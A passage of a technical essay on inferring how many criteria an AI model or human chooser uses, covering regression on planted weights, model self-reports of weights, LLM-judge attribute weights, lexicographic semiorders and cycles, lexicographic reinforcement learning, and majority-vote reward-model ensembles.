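Plunkett and colleagues gave the regression the five attributes, their values for every option and the weighted-sum form, so it only had to estimate the weights. It would have returned five weights for any agent, including one that cared only about ceiling height, one that took a majority vote of the attributes and one that chose at random. The study therefore doesn't test count recovery or identity recovery, because the researchers specified in advance how many attributes there were and which weight belonged to each.

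Five may not always be the right count. The weights are drawn uniformly between −100 and +100, so each has a one in ten chance of falling between −10 and +10. About 41 per cent of characters should have at least one weight that small (1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41). A character with weights of 90, −70, 40, 30 and 2 would make almost the same choices without the last one. Anyone scoring a reported count first has to decide how large a weight must be for its attribute to qualify as a criterion.

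If the tester's supplied list left out an attribute that varied independently of the others, that attribute's influence would look like noise. If the list left out ceiling height, and ceiling height tended to rise with floor area, the regression would credit some of ceiling height's weight to floor area. The estimates might still predict choices well but point to the wrong criterion.

A harder test would train a model to use only a few of the many attributes it sees, then check whether the method can identify those few. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, ran a small related check on models that nobody had trained to hold particular weights. The models chose between drugs described by four attributes. In two control versions, they replaced one attribute with an irrelevant one, either the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border.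 Their regression identified the irrelevant attribute as the main driver of a choice in only 1.6 and 1.1 per cent of cases. This suggests that the regression rarely makes the gross error of treating an irrelevant attribute as the most important one. But an attribute can have some weight without ever having the most, and without planted weights to compare against, the check can't show whether the models ignored the packaging entirely.

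### Asking the model for its weights

If a model could report its own criteria, a tester might not need a list of them. Plunkett and colleagues tested a limited form of this. They showed each model ten more pairs of options per character and asked it to rate, from −100 to +100, how heavily it was weighing each attribute, without stating its choice. They then averaged the ten answers.

The table gives the correlation between the reported weights and the weights estimated by regression from the models' choices. "Report training" means fine-tuning on examples of correct reports.

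| Weights | Report training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted by fine-tuning | Before | .54 | .50 |
| Planted by fine-tuning | After | .74 | .75 |
| The model's own | Before | .46 | .40 |
| The model's own | After | .71 | .70 |

For the planted weights, Plunkett and colleagues trained each model on correct reports for half of the characters and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. The rows for the model's own weights come from 100 new characters, for whom the model had to rely on whatever preferences it already assumed. The improvement on these new characters is the more interesting result, because training on planted weights also made reports about unplanted ones more accurate.

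Common sense doesn't explain the reports. When the original models answered the same questions without fine-tuning, their reports correlated with the fine-tuned models' weights at only .10 and −.01. The fine-tuned models' reports were still far from precise. A correlation of .54 accounts for 29 per cent of the variation in the weights, and one of .75 for 56 per cent.

These reports also don't test whether one can recover how many attributes there are or which ones they are. The prompt listed the five attributes and asked for a number for each, and the researchers discarded any answer that left one out or invented another. An open question, such as what mattered in the choice, would have tested both.

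Self-reports can also go wrong in a model whose choices look right. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open models, whose internal workings they could examine. Partway through training, Qwen3-32B's choices matched the target weights at .82, but its reports matched its choices at only .25. Later the figures were .92 and .83, although nobody had trained the model to report. Two smaller models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, learned to choose about as well, yet their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices. The delay didn't appear in Gemma-4-31B, whose reports either improved with its choices or stayed poor, depending on the training run.

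Atkinson and colleagues then looked for a sign inside the network that a report is trustworthy. They had trained Qwen3-32B by adding small adjustable components called adapters to its layers. When they switched these off layer by layer, the version with accurate reports responded five to six layers earlier than the one with poor reports. They suggest that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for later layers to turn it into words. In support of this, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in the mid-sized Qwen3-14B made its reports more accurate than training all 40.

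They also estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns in 32 pairs of models. The average similarity, on a scale where 1 means identical, was 0.34 for models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the rest. The two groups overlapped, so a low value is weak evidence about whether any one model's reports are accurate. These interventions also act on all five weights together, so they help show where a model keeps its preferences and whether its reports draw on them, but not how many preferences it has.

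Whether a tester can rely on a model's accurate report depends on how the model produces it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, a critique of claims about self-knowledge in language models, credit Plunkett and colleagues with strong controls against guessing from the prompt. Both groups note that the models may have learned a description of their attribute weights along with the weights themselves, without observing anything about the decision as they make it. A tester can rely on a stored description while it matches the model's choices. But if further training changed the choices and not the description, the model would go on reporting its old weights.

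When a model has no planted weights, a disagreement between its own report and a regression on its choices is hard to interpret. Freedman and Toni asked four families of models to choose between two options and name the attribute that mattered most. Their regression predicted 80.4 per cent of the models' choices on new problems, but the attribute the model named matched the one the regression inferred only 61.0 per cent of the time. The models may have misreported, or the regression may have picked the wrong attribute. Predicting the choices well doesn't show which of these happened, since several sets of weights can favour the same option.

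### Eighty-seven attributes in language-model judges

Developers often use language models as judges to decide which of two responses is better. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the regression method to 21 such judges and 50,013 pairs of responses. Each judge gave an overall verdict on every pair and, in separate queries, judged which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, warmth and factual accuracy. Cao and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression that predicted each judge's verdicts from its attribute judgments.

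The main analysis left out two judges that strongly favoured one position. For the remaining judges, the fitted weights predicted about 82 per cent of verdicts. Weights from one half of the data closely matched those from the other half, with a reliability between .911 and .986 after correction for the smaller samples. Different judges' weights correlated at only .609 on average, so the method detects real differences between judges.

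Stable weights can still be wrong, and nobody knows the correct weights here. The researchers chose which 87 attributes to ask about, so 87 is not the number of criteria a judge uses. Many of the attributes overlap. For example, the list includes verbosity, elaboration, detail level and conciseness, and a judge with one standard for length could show sizeable weights on all four. Cao and colleagues say that the weights describe a judge's behaviour, not its internal computation, and that judges may not combine attributes linearly.

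Their regression also differs from that of Plunkett and colleagues in that it records only which response has more of an attribute, as +1 or −1, with 0 when the judge gives no consistent answer. The fitted rule is therefore a weighted vote, which the proof doesn't cover. With three attributes of equal weight, it could produce the same cycle as the chatbot that took a majority vote on accuracy, brevity and courtesy. The data can't show whether a judge actually has such a cycle, because each item is a single pair of responses.

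Cao and colleagues also tested whether developers can set a judge's weights by writing them down. For four judges, they found the weights that would best reproduce a set of reference verdicts, mostly from people. They then put the six most important attributes for each data source into a rubric. They measured how closely the direction of each judge's fitted weights matched the target, where 100 is a perfect match, and how well the judge's original attribute judgments predicted its verdicts.

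| Judge | Match to target weights, before and after rubric | Verdicts predicted, before and after rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 58.9 → 54.2 | 77.1% → 74.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.5 → 74.3 | 80.2% → 76.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 51.2 → 71.5 | 84.6% → 82.0% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 69.9 → 71.9 | 79.4% → 76.2% |

The rubric made all four judges agree more often with the reference verdicts. It moved two judges' weights much closer to the target, barely moved a third's and moved the smallest judge's further away. For all four, the original attribute judgments predicted the judges' verdicts less accurately once the rubric was added, so the rubric did more than change how the judges weighed the same impressions. Cao and colleagues conclude that rubrics don't directly control the weights.

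Telling a language-model judge in writing to weigh accuracy at 0.6 and brevity at 0.4 would therefore not be enough to make it a built agent. Before using the judge to decide whether a test's result is right or wrong, a researcher would have to measure the weights it actually applies, as Plunkett and colleagues did after fine-tuning.

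## Agents that rank their rewards and ignore small differences

An agent that adds its rewards together never chooses in cycles, but an agent that puts one reward first and ignores small differences in it can, even with only two rewards and no noise. Such a rule is easy to write by hand, but several standard ways of training an agent to rank its rewards produce no cycles.

### A cycle from two criteria

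Suppose a delivery robot puts safety first, but treats two routes as equally safe unless their safety ratings differ by more than 1 point. If they are equally safe by this standard, it takes the faster one. This rule is called a lexicographic semiorder. "Lexicographic" means that the robot applies its criteria in a fixed order, just as words in a dictionary are sorted by their first letter, then their second. A semiorder is a ranking that ignores small differences.

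| Route | Safety | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0 |

Routes A and B differ by 1 point on safety, which the robot ignores, so it takes A for its speed. It takes B over C for the same reason. But C and A differ by 2 points, so it takes C for its safety. The robot therefore always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A.

The cycle appears only if the threshold is at least 1 and less than 2. With a threshold of 0, safety decides every pair and the robot ranks the routes C, B, A. With a threshold of 2, speed decides every pair and the ranking is A, B, C. A tester can't set the threshold, but changing the spacing of the routes' safety ratings has the same effect. If the ratings were 0, 3 and 6, or 0, 0.4 and 0.8, the robot with a threshold of 1 would show no cycle.

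A tester who doesn't know the threshold should therefore offer many routes, closely spaced over a wide range, with speed falling as safety rises. At least one triple will cycle if neighbouring routes are within the threshold of each other and the two extremes aren't. Many triples will still be transitive. With five evenly spaced routes, at most five of the ten triples cycle.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) sets out the theory of agents that let any difference in safety, however small, outweigh everything else. Because they have no threshold for ignoring small differences, these agents have transitive preferences, so they produce no cycles. No single score can represent their preferences over a continuous range of options, but some score always can over a finite list, so a tester will see what looks like an agent with one criterion.

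A threshold without another criterion isn't enough to produce a cycle either, but it can cause a false alarm. Suppose the robot cares only about safety and tosses a coin between routes that count as equally safe. It takes A and B equally often, B and C equally often, and C over A every time. This breaks weak stochastic transitivity, because P(A, B) and P(B, C) are 1/2 while P(A, C) is 0. If the tester makes an odd number of comparisons per pair, the majority choices will form a cycle a quarter of the time, however large that number is. Testers can avoid this mistake by counting a cycle only if the choice probability for each preference in it is clearly above 1/2.

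Even a perfectly consistent cycle doesn't show how many criteria produced it. The robot uses two, but a majority vote among three voters, or among the chatbot's three standards, leads to the same choices.

### Tversky's gambles

The rule comes from Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences*, which illustrates it with an employer who hires the more intelligent of two applicants unless their IQ scores are within 3 points, and then hires the more experienced one. Tversky used the rule to create five gambles designed to make people's preferences cycle. The payoff fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents, while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in steps of 1/24. Each gamble was shown on a card that gave the payoff in figures but the chance only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in chance hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to choose the higher payoff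 between neighbouring gambles and the higher chance of winning between distant ones.

Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took a preliminary session, and the eight who showed this pattern returned for five weekly sessions, choosing between each pair 20 times. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the predicted direction, although statisticians still dispute how many of these violations exceed chance. One participant said he took the higher payoff when two gambles were close and the better odds when they were far apart. When asked, he said he didn't think this could make his choices intransitive, but he wasn't sure.

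Tversky then gave 36 other students three versions of the gambles to see how much the spacing mattered. Thirteen showed the pattern with the original set, and six did when he doubled the steps in the chance of winning. The rule predicts fewer cases there because fewer differences fall within the threshold. Eight students showed the pattern when he cut the payoff steps to 10 cents. The rule doesn't predict that drop, since any difference in payoff should decide between gambles whose odds seem equal. Some students may have been weighing payoff against odds, though the numbers are small.

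In another experiment, Tversky asked students to choose between college applicants rated on intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills, and told them that ability mattered most. For each of 15 students who seemed to follow the rule, he used earlier choices to estimate the threshold at which a difference in ability decided the choice. He then made up a new set of applicants for that student, in which neighbours differed in ability by less than the threshold and the highest and lowest differed by more. About 31 per cent of the resulting triples were intransitive, compared with 20 per cent expected under the best-fitting transitive model and 30 per cent under the semiorder. A tester could do the same with an AI system, using one batch of choices to estimate the threshold and the next to look for cycles.

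A cycle of this kind doesn't show that the chooser ignores anything, however. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, compared the threshold rule with one that weighs every difference. In their weighing model, the chance of taking the gamble with the higher payoff is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × d))

where d is the number of steps between the two gambles. If a is positive and b negative, the preference for payoff weakens as the gambles move apart, and it reverses at d = −a/b. Whenever that point falls between 1 and 4 steps, the model predicts the same cycles as a threshold there would. The table compares the model with the choices of Tversky's first participant, averaged over pairs the same distance apart.

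| Steps apart | Took the higher payoff | Weighing model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 82% |
| 2 | 65% | 64% |
| 3 | 43% | 40% |
| 4 | 15% | 20% |

If the threshold were fixed, this participant's figures would stay at one level up to some distance and at another beyond it, but they fall gradually. A threshold that varied from trial to trial could also produce a gradual fall. Ranyard and colleagues found that the weighing model fitted significantly better than the threshold model for about 20 per cent of participants across Tversky's data and four replications. Birnbaum (2010) tested lexicographic semiorders in three further ways and found few people whose choices fitted one.

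Tversky also proved a theorem about agents that compare options one attribute at a time and add up the results. With a single attribute, such an agent never cycles. With two, it must cycle somewhere unless it treats differences on both in the same way, apart from a change of units. With three or more, it must cycle somewhere unless every difference counts in proportion to its size. So if a tester already knows that an agent follows such a rule, a stable cycle shows that the agent uses more than one attribute, but not how many.

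### Offering every option at once

Economists have extended the rule from pairs to larger sets. In Manzini and Mariotti's version (*Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, 2009), the agent discards every option that falls short of the best by more than the threshold on the top-ranked criterion. It then repeats this with the remaining options on the next criterion, and so on until one option is left. Offered all three routes, the robot would discard A, which is 2 points less safe than C, and then take B, which is faster than C. It thus prefers A to B when those are the only routes, but takes B when C is also available.

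Choices from the whole set can reveal the order of an agent's criteria when choices between pairs can't. Suppose each criterion only sorts options into good, neutral and bad, and only a good option eliminates a bad one. One criterion rates A good and B bad, another rates B good and C bad, and another rates C good and A bad. A different criterion decides each pair, so the pairwise choices form the robot's cycle no matter what order the agent applies the criteria in. When choosing from the whole set, the agent takes A if it first eliminates C, B if it first eliminates A, and C if it first eliminates B.

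The number of criteria remains uncertain. If this agent eliminates A first, it makes the same choices as the robot from every pair and from the whole set, but it uses three criteria where the robot uses two. Manzini and Mariotti prove that, for a finite number of finite sets, enough criteria this coarse can reproduce any choices that finer ones produce by successive elimination. A tester's count will therefore depend on what sort of criterion the method allows.

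### Training an agent to follow the rule

Reinforcement learners can use much the same procedure. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that estimates, separately for each reward, how much every action will eventually earn. Apart from occasional random exploration, it chooses as follows:

1. Start with all available actions.
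2. Keep those whose estimate for the top-priority reward is within a tolerance τ of the best.
3. Repeat with each lower-priority reward, considering only the survivors.
4. Pick at random from whatever remains.

With τ = 1, this agent doesn't reproduce the robot's cycle, because the tolerance applies to speed as well as safety. The agent ignores A's 1-point speed advantage over B and B's over C, so it chooses at random within each of those pairs, and it always chooses C over A. These are the same choices made by the robot that cares only about safety. Doubling the speed ratings to 4, 2 and 0 would restore the cycle.

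Skalse and colleagues prove that the agent learns to follow its priorities correctly, but the proof requires the tolerance τ to be smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions. An agent that meets this condition never ignores a real difference, so it has strict priorities and doesn't cycle. Their other family of algorithms, which adjusts the policy directly, shrinks the tolerance towards zero during training, so it also ends with strict priorities.

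*Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) allows more room for trade-offs. The designer sets a slack δ, the total amount of the top-priority reward that the agent may give up for the sake of the others. Small sacrifices at many steps could add up to more than δ, so each choice gets a slack of only (1 − γ)δ, where γ is the discount factor (the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now). In the paper's example, a car may take up to 10 seconds longer to reach its destination to use roads on which it can drive itself. If γ were 0.99, that would leave a tenth of a second at each junction. A tester who offered routes a few seconds apart would find no cycle, even though the designer had asked for 10 seconds of slack. Wray and colleagues note that designers can relax this worst-case limit in practice.

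Whether the agent cycles also depends on which options it measures slack against. The elimination procedure uses the best action available at the time, as does a planning algorithm in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025). But suppose the robot trained with all three routes open and learned that a safety rating of 1 is good enough, since that is within 1 point of the best. If it applied this standard to pairs, it would take B over A and C over A, because A isn't safe enough, and B over C, because B is faster. Its ranking would be B, C, A, with no cycle. A robot that measures slack against the available options also takes B when all three routes are open, so the two would look identical in training. Researchers who want to check a cycle test with such an agent therefore need to offer it the pairs first and see whether it cycles.

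Some designers choose a fixed standard. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, contrast slack ("at most 20 per cent slower than the fastest route") with an absolute threshold ("within 30 minutes"). An absolute threshold caps each option's value before the agent compares options. Each option has the same capped value in every pair, so the choices are transitive. Tercan and Prabhu also show that a common learning algorithm for such thresholds performs badly on many tasks, including ones where the main goal is to reach a place and the other rewards depend on the path taken. *LPPG-RL* (2025) adds that some existing methods need thresholds tuned repeatedly to the scale of the rewards.

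A reward described as lexicographic may not produce cycles. *EvoIdeator* (2026), a method for training a system to generate scientific ideas, uses a reward it calls lexicographic, based on a checklist with five primary items and several secondary ones. An idea that meets at least four primary items scores the number of primary items it meets, and any other idea scores the total number of primary and secondary items it meets. Every idea gets one number, so this reward can't create a cycle by itself. It also doesn't give primary items strict priority, since an idea that meets three primary and three secondary items scores 6, while one that meets all five primary items scores 5.

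### Inferring ranked rewards from choices

Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, work in the opposite direction, from an agent's choices to the ranked rewards behind them. Their method, LORI, assumes that on each reward r_i an option x can be clearly better than y, clearly worse, or not significantly different:

P(x better on i) = 1 / (1 + e^−α_i(r_i(x) − r_i(y) − ε_i))

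Here ε_i is the threshold and α_i says how consistently the agent applies it. Swapping x and y gives the chance that x is worse, and whatever remains is the chance of no significant difference. With two rewards, the chance of choosing x over y is

P(x, y) = P(x better on 1) + P(no difference on 1) × P(x better on 2)

Each additional reward adds a term that counts only if every higher reward shows no difference. The likelihood of a data set is the product of these probabilities over all the observed choices. LORI uses gradient descent to search for the rewards and thresholds that maximize this likelihood. With one reward and a threshold of zero, LORI reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

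Hüyük and colleagues prove that two ranked rewards can produce cycles that a single reward can't. In their example, three options are worth (−0.6, 2), (0, 0) and (0.6, −2) on the two rewards, and every α and ε equals 1. They state that each option beats the next, and the last beats the first, more than half the time. But the formula gives 48, 48 and 55 per cent, because sometimes the agent finds no difference on either reward. Settling those cases by coin toss, as their simulations do, raises the figures to 53, 53 and 56 per cent. With α = 10, which makes the agent more consistent, the formula gives 98, 98 and 88 per cent, so the cycle holds without coin tosses.

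One reward can't produce a cycle in this model for the same reason that one Bradley–Terry score can't, although each win now needs a lead of more than ε. The argument depends on the noise being the same for every option. The agent with three noisy estimates had one reward and still cycled, so a better fit from a two-reward model doesn't prove that an agent has two rewards.

### Whether LORI counts the rewards

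The user has to tell LORI how many rewards to infer. Hüyük and colleagues tested it on simulated cancer treatments, where the expert's first priority was to keep the patient's average white blood cell count at or above a threshold and the second was to shrink the tumour. They used 1,000 choices to fit two rewards with LORI and one with an existing method, T-REX, then tested both methods on 1,000 new choices. They repeated the experiment five times. In a control version, the expert had a single reward that added the two measures together. The table gives the average error in the predicted choice probabilities and the share of choices predicted correctly.

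| Expert's true rewards | One reward fitted (T-REX) | Two rewards fitted (LORI) |
|---|---|---|
| Two, ranked | 0.214; 89.1% | 0.103; 92.4% |
| One | 0.015; 97.0% | 0.025; 96.9% |

LORI returned two rewards for the single-reward expert and predicted its choices about as well as T-REX did, so its output alone would have wrongly indicated a second reward. Comparing the two columns gives the right number of rewards for both experts, because the additional reward halves the error only when the expert has two. This comparison is a promising basis for a counting test, but the result for the two-reward expert was unstable, with LORI's error varying by ±0.089 around its average of 0.103.

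With many rewards, the same comparison would give too low a count. Hüyük and colleagues simulated an agent with ten ranked rewards, generated 10,000 choices, and fitted models with one to ten rewards. The error fell sharply up to three rewards and more slowly up to seven, then levelled off, so a tester who relied on it would miss three rewards. The lowest-ranked rewards rarely matter, since the tenth can decide a choice only if the other nine show no difference. If each of the nine independently showed no difference half the time, all nine would do so in one choice out of 512.

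These simulations provide weaker evidence of identity recovery, because they mostly score predictions instead of comparing the inferred rewards with the true ones. Better evidence comes from liver transplants in the United States, where the official procedure is public. Hüyük and colleagues took about 2.45 million preferences implied by the allocation of livers in 2019, and supplied two measures for each patient: need (how soon they would die without a transplant) and benefit (how much longer they would live with one). LORI's top reward depended almost entirely on need, and the other almost entirely on benefit. No benefit could outweigh a difference in need of more than 65 days. This fits the actual procedure, which offers each organ according to how sick the patient is, then lets doctors decline it and wait for a better match. Nothing in the model forced it to separate need from benefit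 or to rank need first, so LORI seems to have recovered both the content and the order of the criteria. But Hüyük and colleagues had supplied the right two measures and fixed the number of rewards at two. The closest later work, by Chawla and colleagues, uses pairwise choices to infer a mixture of orderings instead of a ranked list of rewards.

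## Reward-model ensembles that decide by majority vote

The delivery robot cycled because it ignored small differences in safety, but an agent that takes a majority vote of three criteria can cycle without ignoring anything. Developers can build such an agent by training several reward models, called an ensemble, and letting each one vote on every pair of responses. An ensemble suits tests of counting methods because developers can copy or replace members and check whether the count changes when it should.

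### Three members, then five

Suppose developers train one reward model on accuracy, one on brevity and one on courtesy, and the three models give drafts A, B and C the same points as in the chatbot's table. The accuracy model ranks the drafts A, B, C; the brevity model, B, C, A; and the courtesy model, C, A, B. By majority vote, the ensemble chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. If it uses the mean, median or lowest score instead, each draft gets a single number, so there is no cycle.

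The developers can now add exact copies of some members. The table gives the votes for and against each choice in the cycle.

| Ensemble | A over B | B over C | C over A | Cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original three models | 2–1 | 2–1 | 2–1 | Yes |
| Plus one accuracy copy and one brevity copy | 3–2 | 4–1 | 3–2 | Yes |
| Plus two accuracy copies | 4–1 | 4–1 | 2–3 | No |

Adding one copy each of the accuracy and brevity models gives the ensemble five members but still only three distinct criteria. The models for any two criteria have at least three of the five votes, so this ensemble makes the same choice as the original from every pair of responses. A tester who sees only its choices can't detect the copies. If two copies of the accuracy model are added instead, the accuracy models have three of the five votes and determine every choice. The tester then can't detect the brevity and courtesy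 models from the ensemble's choices, although both still vote.

A reward model normally gives a response the same score every time, so these cycles are repeatable. But an ensemble with one intended criterion can also produce repeatable cycles. Suppose the developers trained all three models to score accuracy, and each model makes its own small, fixed errors. If three drafts are almost equally accurate, those errors will decide each model's ranking. There are 216 ways for three models to rank three drafts, and 12 of them give a majority cycle. If the errors are independent, the ensemble will cycle on about one such triple in 18.

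### How developers combine real ensembles

Most ensembles of reward models can't cycle, because developers combine the members' outputs into one score. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, note that even reward systems with several dimensions usually decide by a single score or a linear combination. Training one new reward model on an ensemble's votes would also remove the cycle. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, analyse a cycle among three responses with the same two-in-three odds as the chatbot's. No single reward can match those odds, and by symmetry the best fit gives all three responses equal scores. If a network's internal representation doesn't distinguish two of the responses, it doesn't capture the cycle, while a richer representation can capture the cycle but the network's single reward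 still can't fit it.

Majority voting is more common in panels of language models that answer questions or judge responses than in reward-model ensembles. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested it with 15 models. The majority vote was correct on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of them. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

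An ensemble can therefore have far fewer independent voters than members. *Hidden Clones* (2026) estimated that 17 vision-language models amounted to 2.86 independent voters. The calculation uses the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix of the models' errors. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the variation one independent pattern of errors accounts for. The effective number of voters is the square of the eigenvalues' sum divided by the sum of their squares. If the three criteria produced uncorrelated errors, the five-member ensemble with two copies would have nonzero eigenvalues of 2, 2 and 1, and its effective number of voters would be 25/9, or about 2.8.

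That is close to the true count of three, but only because the example is tidy. Seventeen models that all judged accuracy and made unrelated errors would have an effective number of 17, while 17 models with different but closely related standards could have one near 1. A low effective number is good evidence that a panel is redundant, but it doesn't show how many criteria the panel uses.

Members trained on the same data can still disagree enough to act as different criteria. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two judges that differed only in their training seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. A correlation below 0.4 leaves plenty of disagreement, although adding the second judge raised the panel's effective size by only 0.11.

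Sharing most of a network doesn't remove disagreement either. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) put ten reward heads on one copy of the language model Gemma-2B and trained them on the same data. The heads had only 20,480 trainable parameters in total, yet they scored the same responses differently, which the paper attributes to real variation in what they had learned. Even so, their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), a study of networks that predict a robot's motion, notes that heads reading the same internal signal have correlated errors by construction, so their disagreement can't reflect any uncertainty missing from that signal.

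Voting can also hide a criterion that every member shares. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that averaging reduces errors that only one evaluator makes, but a feature that misleads all of them changes the average without causing disagreement. If the accuracy, brevity and courtesy models all slightly favoured confident wording, it would become a fourth criterion, even though no member was assigned to it. Developers who want an ensemble with exactly three criteria should therefore train its members on different rewards, then check how each member's scores respond to features that nobody meant to reward.

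### The fewest orderings that explain the choices

If a tester knows only which option wins each pair, the obvious way to count the agent's criteria is to find the smallest number of orderings that could have produced those results. That number depends on how the agent combines the orderings.

If the agent may switch freely between orderings from one pair to the next, two orderings are enough to produce any set of choices. These can be any ordering of the options and its reverse, because for each pair, one or the other ranks the chosen option higher. The tester would therefore report one criterion for choices without a cycle and two for any others, even if the agent had twenty. The next method for language models avoids this by making the agent switch at random, with the same odds for every pair.

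Majority voting is more restrictive, because every member votes on every pair. An ensemble can still produce any set of winners if it is large enough, as McGarvey proved in 1953. Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues (2017), in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting*, note that his construction uses two voters for each pair:

1. Take a pair in which the agent chooses x over y.
2. Give one voter the ordering x, y, then all the other options in any order.
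3. Give another voter the other options in the opposite order, then x, y.
4. Repeat for every pair.

The two voters both rank x above y but cancel out on every other pair, so x beats y by two votes. For the cycle of drafts A, B and C, the construction gives six voters, two with each of the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Three would be enough, one with each ranking. For N options the construction uses N(N − 1) voters, which is 56 for eight options, although five are always enough for eight.

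The smallest number of voters that can produce a given set of pairwise winners is always odd, because an even-sized ensemble without ties could lose any one member and still make the same choices. A cycle therefore requires at least three voters, and three are enough for every set of pairwise winners among seven or fewer options. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026) recount in *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* that three are not always enough for eight.

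Eggermont, Hurkens and Woeginger showed by computer that three voters can produce every pattern of pairwise majority winners among seven options. Three voters can't produce every pattern among eight. At least two of the three support each winning choice, so a voter picked at random agrees with any given choice at least two-thirds of the time. Shepardson and Tovey found a pattern among eight options for which no mixture of orderings, however many it contains, can guarantee more than 13/20 agreement on every pair. Since 13/20 is less than 2/3, three voters can't produce that pattern.

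Such failures are uncommon. Bachmeier and colleagues report that only 96 of the 6,880 possible patterns of winners among eight options, ignoring relabelling, require more than three voters. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026) show in *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* that the smallest pattern five voters cannot produce has between 13 and 22 options.

| Number of options | Smallest ensemble that could explain the choices |
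|---|---|
| 3 to 7 | 1 or 3 |
| 8 to 12 | 1, 3 or 5 |
| 13 to 21 | 1, 3, 5 or possibly more |
| 22 or more | 1, 3, 5 or more, with at least 7 for some patterns |

If developers built an ensemble with nine different criteria and offered it seven options, this method could never report more than three criteria. Adding options raises that maximum slowly, because the number of voters needed for the hardest pattern grows roughly in proportion to N/log N, where N is the number of options. A tester would also have to record every choice correctly. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan studied a pattern of 23 options that five voters can't produce, and found that reversing a single choice let five voters produce it.

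Even a correct minimum number of voters can exceed the number of distinct criteria, because one criterion can have several votes. An agent with four criteria, one of which had two votes, would act like an ensemble of five. Finding the minimum can also take a long time. The program used by Bachmeier and colleagues ran for six weeks on that 23-option pattern without determining whether five voters could produce it. A later search that used the pattern's symmetry took 22 hours on a laptop.

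### Choices from three or more options

Offering larger sets gives the tester more information, as it did with the robot. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, consider an agent that has several orderings and takes the top option in each set according to any one of them, switching freely between sets. They prove that N − 1 orderings can explain any choices from the subsets of N options.

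Their proof starts with any option b that the agent does not choose when all N are available. For every other option a, it uses an ordering that puts a first and b second. If the agent chooses a from some set, the ordering with a first explains the choice. If the agent chooses b, the set can't be the full one, so at least one option x is missing. The ordering with x first then ranks b above everything else in the set.

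Two orderings are enough to explain an agent's choices among the three drafts. Suppose the voting ensemble follows its usual cycle when choosing from pairs and picks A when offered all three. The orderings A, B, C and C, B, A explain all these choices, so the method reports two criteria for an agent built with three.

Kalai and colleagues prove that as the number of options N grows, the share of possible choice patterns requiring the maximum of N − 1 orderings tends to one. When N is large, an agent that chose at random from each set, but repeated its choice whenever it saw the same set again, would therefore usually need the maximum.

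An orderly agent can also get a high count. Someone who always takes the second-largest of N slices of cake ranks them by size alone, but explaining those choices requires log₂ N orderings, rounded up, which is four for 16 slices. For a voter who always picks the median of 100 candidates on a left–right scale, the method would need between 41 and 91 orderings. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that counting orderings is crude, and suggest that the voter's attempt to balance two opposing considerations may explain the median choice better.

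Finding the smallest number of orderings is hard in general. Apesteguia and Ballester (2007) prove in *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior* that deciding whether K orderings are enough is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

They prove it by converting a problem already known to be this hard into one about choices. The known problem is to decide whether K groups can cover all the points in a network so that every two points in a group are joined by a line. For each point i, they create a set of options containing i, every point not joined to i, and a dummy option that appears in no other set. The agent chooses i from this set.

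If points i and j are not joined, both appear in the set for i and in the set for j. The agent chooses i from one set and j from the other, so no single ordering can explain both choices. If every two points in a group are joined, one ordering that puts the whole group first explains all the group's choices, because each of their sets contains only one member of the group. The smallest number of orderings therefore equals the smallest number of groups, and any fast method for finding it would also solve the network problem quickly.

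The result concerns arbitrary collections of sets. Apesteguia and Ballester show that the calculation takes much less time relative to the amount of data if the tester has the agent's choice from every subset. But 20 options have more than a million subsets, so the choices become difficult to collect.

### Fitting a majority-vote model

A tester could instead write down a probabilistic model of the ensemble and fit it to the choices. Makhijani and Ugander give each option a score on each of three attributes. When the agent compares two options, it adds fresh noise to each difference in scores and chooses the option that comes out ahead on at least two attributes. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the chances that A comes out ahead on each, then

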